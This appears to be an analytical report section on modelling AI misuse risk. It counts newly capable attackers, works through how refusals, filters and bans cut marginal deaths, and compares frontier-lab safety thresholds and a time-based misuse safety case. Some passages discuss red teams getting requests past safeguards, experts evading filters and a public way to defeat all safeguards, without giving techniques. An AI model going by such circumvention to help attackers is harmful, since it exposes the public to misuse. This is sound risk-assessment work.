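The answers also fit together badly. If almost all the damage comes from worms that do at least $10 billion, expected damage of $15 billion a year and a 12% chance of such a worm imply an average of about $125 billion per worm. The superforecasters' figures imply $200 billion. Halstead and Righetti's own upper bound for one worm is about $150 billion, based on scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's. They got hundreds of billions when they scaled up the 2017 attacks, but the Lloyd's scenarios had fewer infected computers and a lower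 cost for each. Security software has also improved since 2017.

The wording of the question may have caused much of the gap. Respondents gave probabilities for different ranges of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by an amount of damage and added the results. The median superforecaster put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.1%. That answer adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year to the total, depending on where in the range the damage falls. Few people can tell whether they think a chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, yet the choice could account for most of the total. A survey can reduce this problem by asking respondents to describe the worst case they consider possible before they assign it a probability.

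The relative increases agree much better than the dollar amounts, falling between three and five times for both groups on both questions. A modeler can therefore have more confidence in the size of the change than in the baseline it multiplies. However, the same small group answered both questions after reading the same 16-page briefing. Nobody will be able to score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result.

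Similar totals can also come from different beliefs about the attackers. Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters mostly agreed on the expected damage to within a factor of ten, but disagreed substantially about which classes of attacker would cause it. Modelers should therefore compare estimates for each class of attacker as well as the total, because measures that stop hobbyists may do little against states.

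## Using the estimate to decide on release and safeguards

A company can use an estimate of the number of capable attackers to decide which test result should trigger safeguards and to estimate how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. AI companies' published safety frameworks already define triggers, but in words instead of numbers, so a modeler has to work out which skill groups the words refer to.

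### Whose uplift the frameworks count

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The equivalent threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". Both descriptions are close to Righetti's group of 20 million science graduates, although OpenAI's word "relevant" might exclude programmers and civil engineers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies attackers by resources instead of training and refers to those with low to medium resources.

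The wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second biological threshold for more capable attackers. OpenAI's applies when a model's help would let an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic's applies when a model could give a well-funded team the help it would otherwise have to get by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. These thresholds concern weapons that almost nobody can make today, so counting newly capable graduates is of little use in judging whether a model has reached them.

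OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention a group of attackers. A system reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. It concluded that Astra had in *Path to Astra*, published in September. At that level, the number of capable attackers depends mostly on who has access to the model. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks.

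| Threshold | Whose uplift counts | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or a system working alone | As above, with millions of deaths possible |
| OpenAI, cyber, both levels | No group named | As in the first row |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Catastrophic", with no number |
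| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-funded teams | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe, with no number |

OpenAI's figures come from a general definition of the harms its framework covers, while the thresholds describe capabilities. None of the companies states how many people must gain an ability before a threshold is met. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 20 million graduates, that could be anywhere from 2,000 people to all 20 million. At Righetti's motivation rate of 0.03 per million per year, 2,000 newly capable people would add one attempt about every 17,000 years, and 20 million would add one every 20 months.

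The threshold for harm also affects which estimates matter. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, so a similar worm would fall far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. California's law on frontier AI has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with that law and the EU's, uses the legal definitions. A worm could therefore meet the threshold in this framework but not the one in OpenAI's other document.

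Basing triggers on capabilities is practical because a company can test what a system does before releasing it but has no such test for how many people want to start an epidemic. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra within days of the relevant evaluations, which would have been difficult if it had needed a new survey of experts on attackers' motives. The estimated number of capable attackers is more useful earlier, when a company is choosing which test result should be the trigger.

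### How safeguards change the head count

Safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans reduce the share of each skill group that gets useful help. For each group,

**people added despite safeguards = newly capable people × (1 − share blocked)**

Suppose there are 10 million novices and 100,000 experts. Without safeguards, an AI system would raise the capable share of novices from 1% to 11% and of experts from 20% to 60%. Experts are 25 times as likely as novices to try an attack. The safeguards stop 90% of the newly capable novices from getting the help they need, but only 30% of the newly capable experts:

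| | Novices | Experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable without safeguards | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.02 | 0.5 | |
| Added attempts per year without safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share blocked | 90% | 30% | |
| Newly capable with safeguards | 100,000 | 28,000 | 128,000 |
| Added attempts per year with safeguards | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

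If an attempt kills 1,000 people on average, the safeguards reduce the marginal risk from 40 deaths a year to 16. They cut the number of newly capable people by 88% but the marginal risk by only 60%, because experts account for seven-eighths of the remaining attempts. If experts' attempts were ten times as deadly, the safeguards would reduce the marginal risk by about a third, from 220 deaths a year to 142.

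The company in this example would gain little from a better filter against novices. Blocking 99% of novices instead of 90% would save 1.8 lives a year on average, while blocking 40% of experts instead of 30% would save 2.

The percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect such a gap. Experts need less help, and their questions can look like ordinary research. Some may also have permission to bypass the filters, since Anthropic exempts certain trusted users. A skilled hacker may also be good at getting around safeguards. A biologist has no such advantage, so the gap might be smaller in biology.

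The share blocked has to be the share of would-be attackers the safeguards stop, not the share of requests they refuse, because someone who is refused can try again. Would-be attackers may also try harder than the average tester. If the safeguards stopped only 70% of the novices who wanted to attack, the remaining marginal risk in the example would be 20 deaths a year instead of 16.

Different safeguards affect different factors in the estimate. OpenAI lists three arguments a company could make about malicious users: that they can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Blocking dangerous help lowers the capable share, monitoring mainly lowers the success rate per attempt, and vetting lowers the motivation rate among people with access.

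### A safety case based on time

Safeguards may slow people down instead of stopping them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its model on this effect. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of effort.

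The company first pays a red team of testers to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long each success takes. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt this work, so the company tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account to the recorded time. The testers should be more skilled than the novices they represent, so that the results are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

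The company then calculates

**yearly risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success**

The average chance of success is the integral of *p*(*t*) × *f*(*t*), where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. AI raises *p*(*t*) by making progress faster, and safeguards lower it because people have to spend part of their time getting around them.

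Suppose that safeguards double the time an AI-assisted attacker needs to make the same progress. With invented figures for success and persistence, the calculation is:

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 30% | 18% |
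| Average | | 0.8% | 7.2% | 3.3% |

With two attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the expected harm is 16 deaths a year without AI, 144 with unprotected AI and 66 with safeguards. The safeguards reduce the marginal risk from 128 deaths a year to 50. The published formula for risk without AI is worth checking before use, because it appears to use the success curve for unprotected AI by mistake. In this example, that error would make the protected system look safer than having no AI at all.

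This model doesn't need a separate capable share, because the success curve already accounts for people who could never succeed.

The estimate's main limitation is its fixed number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and they say that some of their assumptions are false but could be made conservative. If AI doubled the number of attempts to four a year, the expected harm with safeguards would be 132 deaths a year and the marginal risk would be 116, more than twice the original estimate of 50.

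Entering a higher number of attempts only partly solves this, because the scenarios with and without AI need separate numbers. If the modeler uses four attempts a year for both, the baseline includes two attackers who wouldn't have tried without AI, and the marginal risk comes out at 100 instead of 116.

The safety case also covers only novice attackers, and relies on experts' judgment that the system can't raise the risk above the company's limit in any other way. In the earlier example, where expert attackers accounted for most of the remaining risk, that judgment would be wrong unless the limit was high.

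A strength of the method is that the company keeps measuring the risk after release. It releases the system only if the estimated risk is below a chosen limit, continues paying people to look for weaknesses, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the risk is approaching the limit. In one simulation, a way to defeat all the safeguards suddenly becomes public, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attacks take a long time to prepare. A one-month response would be far too slow for an attack that takes days. The simulation also assumes that the news doesn't prompt more people to attempt attacks.

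### What the surveys found about safeguards

The increases in risk reported in the worm survey apply to a world without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti told respondents to assume by default that companies release their models without protections as open weights, which anyone can download and run. They then asked about two other policies. Under one, companies keep their models proprietary and protect them with refusals and other safeguards. Under the other, vetted defenders get unrestricted access four months before an open release.

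The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce risk compared with an immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and about which policy would be best. They expected safeguards to affect mainly less skilled attackers, because sophisticated ones could probably get around them. This supports using a different blocking rate for each skill group.

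Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough for defenders. Most users would probably install an existing patch in that time, but defenders first have to find the flaws and write the patches. Four months is also too short to benefit from checking new software versions with AI, which Halstead and Righetti expect to help only after 6 to 12 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey on epidemics found a larger effect, but for two measures combined. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached a certain skill level in virology. The chance would fall back to about 0.4% if companies kept such models proprietary and well protected and DNA suppliers had to screen their orders. That removes more than 90% of the increase, but a modeler can't use 90% as the effect of AI safeguards,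 because screening would also stop people who never used AI.

### When a downloadable model catches up

A company's safeguards cover only its own system. Once a downloadable model can give the same help, attackers the company refuses can use that model instead. Downloadable models may also refuse dangerous requests, but their developers can't ban users or fix copies people already have. In the estimate, the share of attackers blocked by the company's safeguards then falls to roughly zero, apart from those who can't run the downloadable model or get past its refusals.

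The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), measured how long downloadable models take to catch up in cyber capabilities. In the example with novices and experts, the safeguards prevented an average of 24 deaths a year. If a downloadable model matched the safeguarded model after six and a half months, the safeguards would prevent about 13 deaths in total. A modeler who assumed that the safeguards worked for five years would estimate 120.

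The lag is an average over many abilities, so the ability that matters for a particular attack could spread earlier or later than the average suggests. The lag also may not apply to biology. If someone stole the restricted model and released it, the lag would end immediately.

A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. A company that gives defenders its model at the start and restricts access for everyone else provides a head start of six to seven months, longer than the four months in the worm survey. As long as restricted models keep improving and downloadable models keep following them, safeguards delay each increase in the number of capable people by about six to seven months.

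If the baseline includes the downloadable model, the restricted one adds almost no marginal risk, even without safeguards. Every company could use this argument to remove its safeguards, so the frameworks limit it. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards in response to another developer's less protected system only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

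### How much risk is acceptable

A company needs a limit on acceptable harm before it can use an estimate of 16 extra deaths a year to decide whether to release a system. Clymer and colleagues compare the estimate with such a limit but leave the company to choose it. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and leaves the decision to its leadership, on the advice of an internal group. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The current version instead requires Anthropic to explain whether a system's benefits justify its risks. None of these rules gives an acceptable number of deaths or attacks per year.

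The decision is difficult partly because people can agree on the average and disagree about what it means. In the example, the average of 16 deaths a year comes from about one attempt every 60 years, which kills 1,000 people on average. Some people would treat that like any other 16 deaths a year, while others would pay more to avoid a single large disaster.

The estimate can show whether the disagreement matters. If the 90% interval for the marginal risk runs from 2 to 130 deaths a year, a company with a limit of 500 can release the system and one with a limit of 1 can't, and neither needs further research to decide. With a limit of 20, the decision depends on numbers nobody knows well, and the company needs better evidence or stronger safeguards.

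Benefits require a separate estimate. Without safeguards, the AI system in the example adds one attempt per year for every 26 million newly capable people, so almost everyone a filter stops is harmless. Some of them are students or scientists who need the same help for medical research. A stricter filter that blocked 60% of the newly capable experts instead of 30% would save an average of six lives a year, but it would also slow down legitimate research. Counting attackers doesn't measure how many people would die because of that delay.
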